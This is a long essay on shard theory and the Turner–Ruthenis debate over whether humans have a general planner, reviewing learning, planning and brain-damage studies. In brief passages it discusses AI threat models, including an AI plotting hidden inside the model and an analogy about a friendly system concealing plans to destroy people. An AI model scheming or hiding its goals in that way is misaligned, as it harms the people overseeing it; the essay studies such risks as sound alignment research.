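Shard theory is an attempt to explain where people's motivations come from. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set it out in 2022, and Daniel Filan introduced it on AXRP as a perspective focused on what AI training has in common with how people learn during their lives. Turner has criticized Thane Ruthenis for drawing conclusions about AI from humans. But shard theory also includes such conclusions, and many of its examples are meant for readers to check against their own experience.

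### From a sip of juice to a shard

Pope and Turner assume that most of the brain's circuits start out close to random. The brain then learns by predicting what it will sense next and by repeating what led to reward. Genes build the reward circuits, which respond to simple things such as sugar.

Suppose a toddler flails her arm, happens to grab a carton of juice and gets a mouthful. The sugar triggers her reward circuitry, and her brain strengthens whatever she was doing and thinking just beforehand, a step called credit assignment. The CHAI notice gives friendship as an example. If deciding to tell a joke leads to a friend's rewarding smile, thoughts like that one grow stronger and spread to similar situations.

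Turner thinks that part of this happens through temporal-difference learning, in which a learner predicts how much reward is coming and corrects each prediction using the next one:

error = reward received + value of the next moment − value of the current moment

Say juice is worth 10 and the toddler corrects each prediction by half its error. At first she expects nothing from seeing the carton or from having the straw in her mouth. After one drink, the straw's value is 5. The second time, the carton leads to a straw worth 5, so the carton's value rises to 2.5. The straw's value then rises to 7.5. After the third drink, the carton is worth 5. She is now drawn to the carton before she has tasted anything.

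She has acquired an influence on her decisions that depends on context. It is strong when she is thirsty and can see a carton, and weak in the bath. As she learns more about the house, just imagining juice can trigger the same influence, and she will walk to the kitchen to look for some.

Turner describes a mature shard as thousands of these small influences. In his example of a person who values candy, one influence makes them reach for candy they can see, and another makes them salivate when they are hungry and hear the word "candy". When they are hungry and candy seems obtainable, a third makes getting it a subgoal through the "planning API" (an API is an interface through which one piece of software uses another). Deleting the salivation influence would hardly change how much the person values candy.

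Several shards can influence the same decision. Suppose the toddler is now four and her brother has the last carton. She can snatch it or ask for it. Her juice shard adds 5 points to snatching and 3 to asking, while her fear of being told off subtracts 4 from snatching, so snatching totals 1 and asking totals 3. If each extra point makes an option about 2.7 times as likely, which is roughly how language models choose words, she is about seven times as likely to ask as to snatch. When her father leaves the room, the fear subtracts only 1 point. Snatching now totals 4 and is more likely than asking, although she wants the juice no more than before. These numbers are invented, and the theory doesn't include a rule for how the influences combine.

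So on this theory people have no single built-in goal, but they do plan. In *social agency*, the critic Elias Schmied also reads shard theorists as believing that people plan, with a general planning algorithm growing out of low-level control of movement. Schmied calls shard theory "exactly wrong" and instead traces planning to habits that people learn from each other. Schmied suggests that an animal as clever as a human but with less inborn desire for approval would get very good at meeting its immediate needs and never develop general planning.

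### Whether the planner is separate

Ruthenis accepted shard theory as a good description of most people most of the time, but not of people at their most capable. Turner had imagined a boy who cares about working hard at school. Ruthenis imagined the same boy living on a tropical island, where he has to study from recorded lectures and his grandmother bakes him cakes and never disciplines him. Most of the situations that used to trigger his good habits are gone. Ruthenis argued that the boy can still adopt hard work as a goal, imagine what will distract him and make rules for avoiding it. A defender of shard theory replied that it would take more shards to make the boy adopt this goal and keep it in mind.

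They had a similar argument about spiders. Ruthenis imagined someone who hates spiders and bets that they can sleep in a haunted house. They never picture the night in detail, so their dislike of spiders isn't triggered until they wake with one on their nose. Someone who knows they hate spiders can check every plan for spiders in advance. The defender agreed that people could learn this check but thought it would be useless by itself, because without some learned aversion, the person would notice that the plan involved spiders and carry on with it.

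Both examples reflect a disagreement about the single-mechanism claim. Ruthenis thinks the planner is a fairly simple algorithm, roughly the same for every goal, and that nearly all the complexity is in the world model it works on. On this view, the planner can use only knowledge that the world model represents explicitly, so people have to study their own urges before they can plan around them. The defender saw no separate planner and thought people plan by feeding each thought into the next, much as a language model writes a long answer by repeatedly adding a word and reading the result back in. Turner's "planning API" sounds closer to a shared component, but he may have meant it only as shorthand.

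Ruthenis and shard theory's defender both appealed to introspection. Ruthenis thought of shards as urges that people consciously feel, and wrote that "it sure seems to me" that people can satisfy them in advance without feeling them. The example was again Steven Byrnes's cake, this time ordered by someone who feels sick at the thought of food but knows they will want the cake next week. The defender equated a positive temporal-difference error with the feeling of realizing that an idea is actually pretty good.

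Neither observation helps much. Byrnes suggests that the person might order the cake because they think of themselves as someone with foresight, but a defender of shard theory can call that another shard. Ruthenis also admitted being unsure how the system that anticipates the shards works or why it appears.

Their predictions about behaviour are more useful. The defender expected values formed early to outlast those formed later, and would bet that few children who learn "don't kill" and "be a good friend" later abandon these for an ideology. Ruthenis pointed to effective altruists and others who try to live by abstract conclusions, but the defender suspected that most of them had added new justifications to old motives. Researchers could investigate this by following people for some years and comparing what they say they value with what they give up for it.

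### What an analogy needs

Turner's main objections to Ruthenis came in December 2023, in reply to the essay arguing that current AI provides nearly no data about human-like AI. Turner objected that the classic arguments for AI risk concern systems that have never existed and might never exist. Ruthenis answered that the arguments generalize from humans, who do exist, and from the idealized agents that humans resemble when they pursue a goal most effectively.

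Turner's reply that people also tend to care about each other and not to destroy the world was a criticism of the reasoning, not a prediction that AI would be kind. He argued that a conclusion is unreliable if it reverses when someone picks a different comparison, unless there is a clear reason to prefer one of them. Insurers face the same problem with a marathon runner who smokes, since runners live longer than average and smokers die younger.

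His remedy was to ask for a shared causal mechanism. An engineer can use an electrical circuit to study a weight on a spring, because roughly the same equation governs both:

- **Spring:** mass × x″ + friction × x′ + stiffness × x = 0
- **Circuit:** inductance × q″ + resistance × q′ + (1/capacitance) × q = 0

Here x is the weight's position, q is the charge on the capacitor, and the marks stand for rates of change. With little friction, a one-kilogram weight on a spring of stiffness 100 newtons per metre bobs about 1.6 times a second. A circuit with an inductance of one henry and a capacitance of a hundredth of a farad oscillates at the same rate. But the engineer can't learn from the circuit whether the spring will rust, because the equations don't cover rust.

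Turner granted that a smart system with goals could do bad things, and he expected such systems eventually. He wanted to know what humans and future AI share that would make an AI reliably pursue internal goals across contexts. He put the chance of a huge catastrophe at 5% to 15%, and thought the danger would come from "scaffolding", software that calls a model repeatedly and turns it into an agent. Ruthenis was more worried about plotting hidden inside the model. The choice of comparison matters in practice because safety researchers would respond to these two dangers very differently.

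These objections apply to the carry-over claim much more than to introspection. Turner could fully accept someone's account of their own planning and still ask why an AI would plan that way. Shard theory does give some reason to distrust such accounts, since nobody could list thousands of small influences by observing themselves. But that is an inference from the theory, and Turner didn't use it against Ruthenis. It would be wrong to count him or Pope among those who reject introspective evidence outright.

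Ruthenis replied that the label "AI" was misleading, and that the right comparison for a machine both generally intelligent and powerful enough to be frightening was humans, the only known systems that are both. One commenter thought that current language models were still significant evidence, and compared them to an alien animal, as smart as a chimpanzee, that scientists had captured and made friendly. Ruthenis compared them to a puppy that a pre-industrial tribe adopts from a nearby technological city. The puppy's loyalty wouldn't show whether the city planned to wipe out the tribe for its resources.

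The comparison with the puppy is too strong. A more powerful AI may well come from the same companies and similar training as today's models, whereas a puppy has little in common with a city's rulers. The two sides dispute how much the newer system would share with the older ones.

Ruthenis also thought the burden of proof was on developers to show that their systems won't have the dangerous properties humans have. Turner considered that too high a bar. This is a dispute about how to act under uncertainty, and it gives no further reason to expect AI to resemble humans. Ruthenis's point that both sides may be generalizing from the wrong classes of systems weakens Turner's position, but it gives no such reason either, since it doesn't supply the mechanism Turner asked for.

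One of Turner's own remarks contains a possible answer to him. He and Pope argued in 2022 that humans are an untapped source of evidence about alignment. An objector wrote that AI won't undergo the same evolutionary pressures as people, so plans that rely on empathy are naive. Turner replied that by this reasoning planes couldn't fly, because nobody had evolved them for flight. This is a good reply, but it also helps Ruthenis. Birds and planes have different origins, but both stay up because of how air behaves. If difficult tasks require a general planner as flight requires lift, people and AI could both have one without learning it in the same way. Ruthenis would still have to show that the tasks require it.

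### Shard theory by its own standard

As a mechanism for his own comparison, Turner proposes that brains and AI systems both start as roughly random networks and change in small steps through prediction and temporal-difference learning, and that this produces influences tied to particular contexts.

The first part fits language models well, since they start from random parameters and learn mostly by predicting text. The part about reward fits less closely, because some common methods of training models with rewards don't predict reward moment by moment. One method, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, has the model write several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Nobody knows in detail how the brain assigns credit. Language models do resemble the brain in how they learn, but less closely than the spring resembles the circuit.

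Even if two systems learn in exactly the same way, this suggests only that both may acquire influences tied to context, not that they will acquire the same ones. Which influences each acquires depends on what it encounters and what rewards it.

Shard theory's evidence about humans includes a lot of introspection. In the introduction to his posts on the theory, Turner tells readers that they probably care more about people they can see, and attributes this to the circumstances in which they learned to care about a friend called Bill. He has also written that he is "pretty confident" nothing in his brain computes an exact, ready-to-maximize formula for his values. He may be right, but he couldn't have learned this by introspection. One early reader said the theory passed their "intuitive smell test" and added, from introspection, that switching between shards seems to take energy, as programmers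 notice when someone interrupts them.

The same reader mentioned evidence that doesn't depend on self-report. In 1920, John Watson and Rosalie Rayner let an 11-month-old known as Little Albert play with a white rat, and struck a steel bar behind him whenever he touched the rat. Albert soon cried at the sight of the rat, and later at a rabbit, a dog and a Santa Claus mask. This looks like a learned influence spreading to similar contexts, although the experiment involved only one child. Ordinary theories of conditioning also predict this result, so it isn't specific to shard theory.

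Introspection can also count against details of the theory. One of its authors guessed that even advanced shards share a world model, but admitted having too little evidence to say much about how they interact. A reader replied that in some forms of therapy, people converse with different "parts" of themselves, and these parts seem to have at least partly separate views of the world. A patient's sense of having separate parts can't settle whether shards share a world model, because each part might be drawing different memories from one shared store, as sad people more easily recall sad events.

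In *Shard Theory*, ErisApprentice (2024) compared the theory with psychology and neuroscience. Its emphasis on context resembled known kinds of learning such as conditioning, but it didn't address top-down influences, which may make people's values depend less on the situations where they learned them. For example, a child who hears that some berries are poisonous may stop wanting them everywhere at once, even if the berries have never made the child ill. Pope and Turner could reply that the child's world model now predicts illness, and that the child avoids the berries because of an existing aversion to illness. This reply is reasonable, but it gives a larger role to general knowledge, which Ruthenis's planner also uses.

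Turner has since become more confident in the theory's claims about AI systems. He now writes in his introduction that later experiments, including a study of a maze-solving network, provided strong evidence that AI systems learn a blend of goals that different situations activate. This evidence meets his standard better than any example about juice or friendship because it comes from the AI systems themselves.

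### Inherited values

In 2022 the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that shard theory conflicts with evidence that values are heritable. Heritability here is the share of the differences in people's values that genetic differences account for. Researchers often estimate it by comparing twins. If scores on some measure of values correlate at 0.60 for identical twins and 0.35 for fraternal twins, a standard method is to double the difference, which gives a heritability of 50%.

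Miller took shard theory to be close to a "blank slate" view, in which genes supply a few crude rewards that everyone shares and experience shapes the rest. He argued that heritability should then fall as children grow up and gain experience, but that it rises for several traits. He also cited brain-imaging studies that found genetic influences throughout the cortex, including in regions that Pope and Turner thought develop mostly through learning.

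Pope was surprised by this reading. He guessed that genes explain about half the variation in a typical trait, including values. He saw no reason for reward circuits to be the same in everyone, and cited the domestication of foxes, which would have been impossible if the animals hadn't already varied. Reward also continues to act throughout life. An AI system that learns from reward behaves randomly at first and increasingly reflects its built-in reward as training continues, so genetic influence on people could grow in the same way.

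Miller also objected to the claim that genes can't directly locate concepts a person learns later, such as "my friend" or "death". He thought the same reasoning would imply that genes couldn't build a spine or a retina. Pope answered that he was describing a constraint on how inborn circuits can interact with a learned world model, much as chemistry constrains what a cell can do. He accepted that genes influence values, and the constraint raises the question of how they do so.

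Pope also made a weaker argument, that most of the brain's content must come from learning because the genome has only about three billion base pairs. Turner himself objected that a short program can produce far more data than it contains. A few lines of code can print a billion digits of pi, for example. Miller added that genes can rely on regular features of the world, such as gravity, to complete the brain's development. Lungs need air to develop properly, but it would be odd to say that they learn their structure from the atmosphere.

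Pope's reply reconciles shard theory with Miller's figures. Two children who differ from birth in how rewarding they find company could develop very different friendship shards, and a twin study would record the difference as heritable. But Pope also said that the theory doesn't strongly predict any particular level of heritability and probably rules out only extreme genetic determinism, so twin studies can do little to confirm it.

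The reply also makes it harder to draw reassuring conclusions about AI from humans. The more people's values depend on inherited reward circuits, the less we can infer about an AI's values from a learning method it shares with people. An AI with different rewards could form shards just as people do and still end up with none for kindness, unless it acquired one from human writing.

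## Evidence from human behaviour and the brain

Ruthenis and the defenders of shard theory disagree about whether people have a separate planner, and both checked their answers against how their own minds seem to work. Experimenters can study the same question by observing people's behaviour and measuring their brain activity. Their results bear on the first four claims, which concern people's capacity to pursue many goals, the process they use, whether a single mechanism carries out that process, and whether that mechanism is fully general.

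### When a reward loses its value

Someone who presses a key that delivers a reward may be doing it for the reward or out of habit. Psychologists distinguish the two by making the reward worthless, a method called outcome devaluation. A person who was pressing for the reward will stop, while a person acting from habit will continue, at least for a while.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, analysed the key presses of 107 students in Málaga. When one pattern appeared on the screen, pressing a certain key sometimes produced a gold bar. When another appeared, a different key sometimes produced a diamond, worth the same as the gold bar. Some students trained for two blocks on a single day, and others for 12 blocks over three days. The students then read that one of the rewards would now cost them money. They kept pressing keys without seeing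 the results, so they couldn't learn from new losses.

Both groups pressed much less for the reward that now cost them money. A statistical analysis sorted the 107 students into two clusters, 71 who adjusted strongly and 36 who adjusted less. Of the 52 students who trained longer, 40 were in the strongly adjusting cluster, compared with 31 of the 55 who trained briefly. This is the opposite of what we would expect if practice had turned the presses into habits. The 36 students who adjusted less tended to rate the costly reward as more pleasant than the others did, which suggests that some of them had misunderstood the message.

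Other researchers have had similar trouble creating habits in the laboratory. de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) reported five failed attempts in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, also failed with a different test, in which pressing the key prevents the reward. People do have habits, though. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues note that people often fall back on what they practised when they have to respond very quickly, while the same people follow the current goal when they have more time. This fits Skade's example of the driver who misses the turn to the doctor's office.

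In the Málaga experiment, one sentence on a screen redirected behaviour that some students had practised for three days. Only the goal had changed, so in this small setting the students could be retargeted. But they only had to remember which key produced which reward, without searching for a plan.

### Planning in the two-step task

To detect planning, researchers need a task in which someone who plans would choose differently from someone acting out of habit. Daw, Gershman and colleagues designed the best-known one in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011). The player first chooses between two symbols. Each usually leads to its own second screen, but 30% of the time it leads to the other symbol's screen. There the player makes another choice, which may pay money. The chances of payment drift slowly, so the player has to keep learning.

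Suppose symbol A usually leads to a green screen and symbol B to a blue one, and a player thinks that either screen pays half the time. The player chooses A, lands on the blue screen by bad luck, and wins. They now think the blue screen pays 70% of the time. Someone who repeats whatever paid off will choose A again. A planner will work out what each symbol is worth:

- **A:** 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.56
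- **B:** 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.64

The planner will therefore switch to B, even though A has just led to a win.

Seventeen people played 201 rounds each. Winning made them more likely to repeat their first choice, as habit predicts, but this effect depended on whether the usual screen had followed, as planning predicts. The model that fitted best mixed the two, with a median weight of 39% on planning and 61% on habit. Daw and colleagues also scanned the players' brains. A signal in the striatum, a region deep in the brain that responds to unexpected rewards, reflected both calculations, although they had expected it to reflect habit alone. The planning component was larger in players whose choices showed more planning. Habit and planning may therefore be less separate than the design assumes. If so, a researcher would find it hard to isolate the planner and edit only that.

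The 39% figure probably understates how much people can plan. In 2019, Feher da Silva and Hare showed in *Humans are primarily model-based and not model-free learners in the two-stage task* that people given more detailed instructions mostly planned and showed little or no sign of habit. They also found that many players misunderstand the task, and a perfect planner who misunderstands it can make choices that look like a mixture of planning and habit. Simulations in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* showed that planning earns no more than habit in the original version of the task, so players also had little incentive to plan.

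Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and colleagues (2022), in *Explicit knowledge of task structure is a primary determinant of human model-based action*, gave people almost no instructions. Their version used circles that lit up on a screen, and players had to discover which choice usually led where. After three 300-round sessions, only 10 of 67 healthy volunteers showed clear signs of planning. The researchers then explained the structure to 41 of the other 57, and 21 of them began to plan in the next session, compared with one of the 16 who received no explanation.

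Even in the first session, the volunteers pressed the second key after about 400 milliseconds when the expected circle lit up and about 510 when the other one did. Some part of the brain was therefore predicting the next circle before most people used that prediction to choose. This result fits well with Ruthenis's argument that a planner can use only the knowledge that the mind represents explicitly. It also fits a mind made of several learners that share little with each other.

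### How far ahead players look

The two-step task requires people to look only one step ahead. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, studied a harder game, a variant of noughts and crosses in which players try to get four pieces in a row on a 4-by-9 board. It has about 12 quadrillion unfinished positions, too many for anyone to memorise.

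The researchers built a model that uses heuristics to guide its search, as Wentworth thinks people do. The model scores a position by counting useful features, such as three pieces in a row with a gap. It then looks ahead from the move that seems best. If a move scores 2.3 but the opponent's best reply would reduce that to 0.3, the model turns to another move that scores 1.8. It drops unpromising moves early and sometimes overlooks a feature, as people do.

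After the researchers fitted the model to each of 40 players, it correctly predicted about 41% of the moves left out of the fitting, far more than chance. They compared it with 22 alternatives and found that models that didn't look ahead could not explain people's moves well. The model also predicted behaviour it had not been fitted to. It took longer on positions where people took longer, and in a separate experiment with ten players, its search included many of the squares they looked at. This is some of the best evidence for the process claim, because it doesn't rely on anyone's account of their own thinking.

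The model fitted best when it looked four to six moves ahead, which is further than players said they looked, so their own accounts appear to be a poor guide. But the fitted model often keeps searching after its choice has stopped changing. A version that stops sooner gives lower estimates, so the players' accounts may be more accurate than the comparison suggests.

In another experiment, 30 people played five sessions and gained about 90 points on a chess-style rating scale. The researchers attributed 36 points to looking further ahead and 46 to overlooking fewer features. The players' sense of which features were valuable did not improve, apparently because it was already about right at the start. This supports Ruthenis's prediction that people can play a new game sensibly on the first attempt, but it doesn't show whether they worked out the features' value from the rules or already knew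 it from similar games. Among 1,000 users of a mobile version, who started with a worse sense of the features' value, both that sense and planning depth improved.

In *Searching for answers*, a commentary on the study, Gobet and Waters (2023) observe that researchers have long argued about whether experts search more or recognize more. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that search and recognition are connected. Their better players were also better at reconstructing the game's important features from memory. Someone who sees those features faster can evaluate more positions per second, and so look further ahead. If that is right, the players improved their search by learning about one game, which wouldn't help them plan something unrelated, such as a holiday.

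The rules of a game are still given in advance, so games leave open Leon Lang's question of how a planner knows which constraints to consider. Mark Ho, David Abel and colleagues (2022) addressed part of this question in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*. They asked people to find routes through mazes with several obstacles and then tested their memory. People remembered the obstacles that mattered to a good route better than the others, which suggests they planned with a simplified version of the maze. But all the obstacles were visible from the start, unlike the constraints on most errands.

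### New tasks from instructions alone

A rat needs many trials to learn a task that a person can do after hearing one sentence. *Banishing the Control Homunculi in Studies of Action Control and Behavior Change* gives the example of tapping your right foot whenever you see the letter x on a page. Almost anyone could do this without practice, even though hardly anyone has done it before.

Psychologists study this ability by combining rules into new tasks. *It's Hard to Prepare for Task Novelty* describes a design in which each task has a logical rule, a rule about meaning and a rule about which finger to use. For example, a person might have to press with the left index finger if two words both name something sweet, and with the middle finger if they don't. Four rules of each type make 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 tasks. According to the review *Cognitive Control*, people can respond correctly on the first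 trial of a combination they have never seen.

People also get better at following new instructions in general. In *Learning the Abstract General Task Structure in a Rapidly Changing Task Content*, Pereg, Harpaz and colleagues (2021) ran five experiments in which every short block had two new rules. Participants responded faster as the experiments went on, even though the rules kept changing. But *It's Hard to Prepare for Task Novelty* found that warning people that the next task would be new did not help them. If people have a special mechanism for handling new tasks, they apparently can't get it ready before they know what the task is.

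These experiments support the capacity claim better than the devaluation tests do, because the goals are new and given in words. They offer much less support for a general planner, because participants already knew what "sweet", "both" and "left" meant and only had to combine these familiar parts. A small number of parts can cover an enormous range of tasks. If each task combined one rule from each of ten types, with four rules per type, a person would need to know only 40 rules to perform 4^10 tasks, or just over a million.

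### Useful knowledge that people fail to use

In one puzzle, a doctor must use rays to destroy a patient's stomach tumour. Rays strong enough to destroy it would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would harm neither. Only about one person in ten thinks of the solution, which is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak used this medical problem, devised by the psychologist Karl Duncker, in *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980) and a 1983 follow-up. People first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. The roads to it are mined so that small groups can pass but a large force would set off the explosives. The general sends small groups down many roads at once, and they meet at the fortress. After reading the story, only about three in ten people solved the medical problem unaided.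 When the researchers hinted that the story might help, the total rose to about three-quarters.

Most people could therefore apply the idea but didn't think of it, even though they had read it minutes earlier. Similarly, few of the volunteers with the lighted circles discovered the structure of the task, but half could plan with it once someone explained it. Laboratory tests of planning usually supply the relevant facts, so they may make people look more general than they are when they have to find the facts themselves. But neither result shows a limit in kind rather than degree. Ruthenis can say that these people had the full ability and needed more practice at using it, and Gick and Holyoak found that comparing two such stories made people more likely to see the connection.

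Training studies test whether practice in one area improves thinking in another. *Cognitive Training* pooled 14 meta-analyses covering 21,968 people who had trained with memory exercises, video games, music, chess or active games. Training improved performance on similar tasks, but its effect on distant tasks was negligible and disappeared when the researchers allowed for placebo effects and journals' tendency to publish positive results. A smaller study, *Comparison of Cognitive Change after Working Memory Training and Logic and Planning Training in Healthy Older Adults*, trained planning directly, and its 97 participants, aged 65 or over, improved only on the tasks they had practised.

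The training studies are evidence against a single planner that serves every goal and improves with practice, because practice on one task should then help with all the others. They provide little evidence about whether people have a general planner that practice doesn't improve. A satnav doesn't get better at calculating routes by calculating a thousand of them, but stored traffic reports would help it choose better routes on the roads they cover. People could likewise have one fixed planner and spend their lives collecting knowledge for it to use.

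### Why the g factor doesn't prove a single mechanism

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. Charles Spearman reported this in 1904 and proposed a general factor, g, to explain it. In a typical set of tests, g accounts for 40% to 50% of the differences in people's scores. Ruthenis cites g in the December 2023 essay, and it is natural to read g as a measure of how good each person's general problem-solving mechanism is.

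The statistics don't require such a mechanism. Imagine 11 independent mental processes and 11 tests. Each test draws equally on five of the processes, and every pair of tests has exactly two in common, an arrangement that is mathematically possible. Any two tests will then correlate at 2/5, or 0.4. When all the correlations are equal, the share of the differences that one factor can account for is:

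(1 + (number of tests − 1) × correlation) / number of tests = (1 + 10 × 0.4) / 11 ≈ 45%

This looks just like g, although no process contributes to more than five of the 11 tests. Godfrey Thomson made the same kind of argument against Spearman in 1916.

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway developed the idea in *Process Overlap Theory* (2016). In their theory, most tests need some of the same control processes, such as keeping a goal in mind and ignoring distractions, as well as more specific skills like rotating shapes mentally. A strong skill can't make up for a weak control process, so someone who loses track of the question will get it wrong however large their vocabulary. The control processes therefore limit performance on many tests, which is why scores rise and fall together.

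In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), Han van der Maas, Conor Dolan and colleagues proposed a different explanation, mutualism, in which separate abilities help each other grow during childhood. Reading well helps a child learn arithmetic from books, and knowing arithmetic helps the child understand some of those books. In a simple version with two abilities, each ends up at its own natural limit plus a fifth of the other's final level. A child whose limits are 60 for reading and 40 for arithmetic will reach about 71 and 54. If the two limits are uncorrelated across children and vary equally, the final abilities will still correlate at about 0.38.

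Both theories are compatible with a single planner. They only show that g doesn't prove there is one. Also, g describes differences between people, so if every human had exactly the same planner, it would cause no differences in test scores and contribute nothing to g.

### Brain damage and the multiple-demand network

In *Broad domain generality in focal regions of frontal and parietal cortex* (2013), Evelina Fedorenko, John Duncan and Nancy Kanwisher scanned the brains of people doing seven tasks, including arithmetic and remembering locations. Certain regions towards the front and upper back of the brain became more active when almost any of the tasks got harder. Duncan calls these regions the multiple-demand network.

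Language areas lie close to parts of this network, and some philosophers and psychologists think that complex thought depends on language. In *Fluid intelligence is supported by the multiple-demand system not the language system* (2018), Alexandra Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues studied 80 people with brain damage to separate the roles of the two systems. They mapped both systems using scans of healthy people, then measured how much of each patient's damage fell within each one. Damage to the multiple-demand network predicted a loss of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Damage to the language system did not, but it did predict trouble listing words quickly.

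This evidence bears on cfoster0's theory that language explains why humans pulled ahead of other animals. Adults who have lost much of their language system can apparently still solve new puzzles, so doing so doesn't require language at the time. But these patients all grew up with language, which may have shaped whatever they used instead.

Studies of brain damage disagree about which regions matter. *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* compared 227 patients with 165 healthy people on a hard version of Raven's matrices, a pattern-completion test. Only patients with frontal damage did worse, especially if the damage was on the right. The multiple-demand account predicts that damage further back would also lower scores. *A Meta-Analysis of Relationships between Measures of Wisconsin Card Sorting and Intelligence* mentions an older study that found no link between frontal damage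 and scores on a similar test.

People with frontal damage can also know a goal but fail to pursue it. *Binet's Error* describes one of Duncan's tests, in which people watch pairs of letters and digits flash past. They have to read out only the letters on one side and switch sides when a cue appears. Patients with frontal damage often fail to switch, even though they understand and can remember the instruction. If people have a place where a goal controls behaviour, then remembering the goal isn't enough to put it there. A researcher hoping to retarget a mind would have to find the place that controls behaviour.

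The network's broad response doesn't show that a single mechanism handles all the tasks. A brain scan averages over small cubes of tissue that each contain hundreds of thousands of neurons or more, so different neurons within a cube could be handling different tasks. *Functional connectivity of task context representations in prefrontal nodes of the multiple demand network* describes evidence that prefrontal neurons form groups that appear and dissolve as an animal moves from one phase of a task to the next. It doesn't establish whether any neuron could join any group or whether each has its own specialities.

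### Parts that tasks share

In *Multi-task connectivity reveals flexible hubs for adaptive task control* (2013), Michael Cole, Jeremy Reynolds and colleagues studied how the network communicates with the rest of the brain by scanning 15 people as they performed the 64 tasks made from logical, meaning and finger rules. A network of frontal and parietal regions, which overlaps heavily with the multiple-demand network, changed its connections from task to task more than other networks did. The researchers could tell which task a person was doing from the pattern of connections, and patterns from practised tasks helped identify new tasks with the same rules. They called the regions "flexible hubs".

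These connections seem to matter for performance. In *Quantifying the Reconfiguration of Intrinsic Networks during Working Memory*, people were more accurate when control networks had stronger links with the brain region controlling the hand they used to respond. A hub that connects whichever regions a task requires is goal-neutral, and it comes closer to the single-mechanism claim than anything in the behavioural studies. But such a hub could pass signals between regions without doing any planning itself.

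Electrodes can show which neurons represent what, as scans can't. Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025), in *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, trained two monkeys on three tasks. Each task showed a coloured shape, and the monkeys answered by looking towards a corner of the screen:

| Task | What the monkey judges | Where it looks |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | Shape | Upper left or lower right |
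| C1 | Colour | Upper left or lower right |
| C2 | Colour | Upper right or lower left |

C1 therefore combines the judgement from C2 with the eye movements from S1. The researchers recorded from five brain regions, including 480 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex, at the side of the front of the brain. A program trained to identify the colour from these neurons during C2 could also do so during C1. The two tasks required different eye movements, so the program must have been detecting the colour itself. A program trained on eye movements in S1 also worked in C1. The monkeys' brains had apparently reused the same patterns of activity across tasks. On each C1 trial, the colour pattern also predicted the eye-movement pattern that followed.

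The monkeys got no signal when the task changed and had to work it out from their rewards. As they discovered that C1 had begun, the colour pattern grew stronger and the shape pattern weakened. Tafazoli and colleagues suggest that the brain's representation of the current task selects which parts to use. *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations* reports another pattern that was reused within a single memory task. Animals whose patterns overlapped more performed better.

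The evidence for reuse is limited. The researchers trained the monkeys for months and used only three tasks, which they had designed to share parts. The tasks required little planning, since the monkeys only had to choose a corner of a screen. The colour pattern carried over best in the prefrontal cortex, less well in three other regions and not significantly in the striatum, though the eye-movement pattern carried over in all of them. So the same brain seems to use both shared and task-specific patterns.

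### Telling one planner from recombined parts

Suppose Ana plans how to move a piano, attack in a chess game and handle a difficult conversation. A single planner in her brain might produce all three plans, or her brain might combine familiar parts in a new way each time. In either case, we would expect her to be able to pursue new goals, her scores on different tests to correlate and her frontal cortex to be active throughout.

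Researchers could test whether people rely on a single general planner by training someone on a game like four-in-a-row until they look further ahead, then measuring how far ahead they look in an unrelated task. Depth should rise in both tasks if it belongs to a single planner that improves with practice, but only in the game if the person got faster at seeing rows of pieces. Researchers would need to fit a search model to each task, as van Opheusden and colleagues did for four-in-a-row, because ordinary scores reflect both planning and knowledge. The training studies suggest that depth wouldn't carry over, but they didn't measure it.

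Disrupting a brain region would provide another test of whether people have a single planner. If they do, disrupting it should make a person worse at every kind of planning, in proportion to the number of steps required, while short tasks with the same materials stay easy. If planning relies on many parts instead, disrupting one should impair only the tasks that use it. But nearly every task uses certain parts, such as memory for the current goal, so losing one of those would look like losing a planner. Losing the shared workspace in global workspace theory, through which specialized processes make information available to each other, would look the same.

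The most direct test would be to change the goal, as Wentworth proposes for AI. A researcher would find the brain activity that represents Ana's goal of giving the piano away, change it to represent keeping the piano, and see whether she made a competent new plan with suitable subgoals. Nobody can do this with people. The task representation in the monkeys' brains is perhaps the nearest thing to a replaceable goal, but the researchers only observed it.

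This test could also produce a mixed result. Ana might have one selector that accepts any goal and arranges many specialized parts to pursue it. Changing the goal would redirect her, as Wentworth expects, but how well she planned would depend on whether she had suitable parts. Shard theorists would be right that much of her ability is specific to certain contexts, and Ruthenis that something goal-neutral directs it.

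### How the four claims fare

The evidence that people have a capacity for general-purpose search is strong. People change what they do when a reward loses its value, and they carry out tasks correctly the first time they hear the instructions. The laboratory tasks are small and use familiar parts, but Wentworth's list of one man's jobs suggests that the capacity extends well beyond them.

People do search for plans in some situations, and the four-in-a-row study shows this without relying on their own reports. How often they do so in everyday life is much less clear. Many people in the two-step experiments didn't plan until someone explained the task, and when researchers explain everything in advance, an experiment can't show how people find a problem's constraints for themselves.

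Some brain regions contribute to a very wide range of tasks, and at least some tasks share patterns of activity. Both facts fit a single planner, but they fit a set of recombined parts at least as well. The evidence from monkeys slightly favours recombined parts, because researchers have observed such parts in monkeys but have not yet observed a single planner.

None of these experiments could show that human thought is fully general, in the sense that no kind of problem is beyond it, because each tests only problems that its designers understood. They count somewhat against the idea that a mind either has general intelligence or lacks it. In the study of 80 patients, fluid intelligence fell further in people with more damage to the multiple-demand network, with no obvious point at which it disappeared. Ruthenis could answer that the damage reduced the patients' memory and speed but left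 the mechanism intact. Testing that answer would require specifying what a patient without the mechanism could not do, even with unlimited time and paper.

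## Search inside trained neural networks

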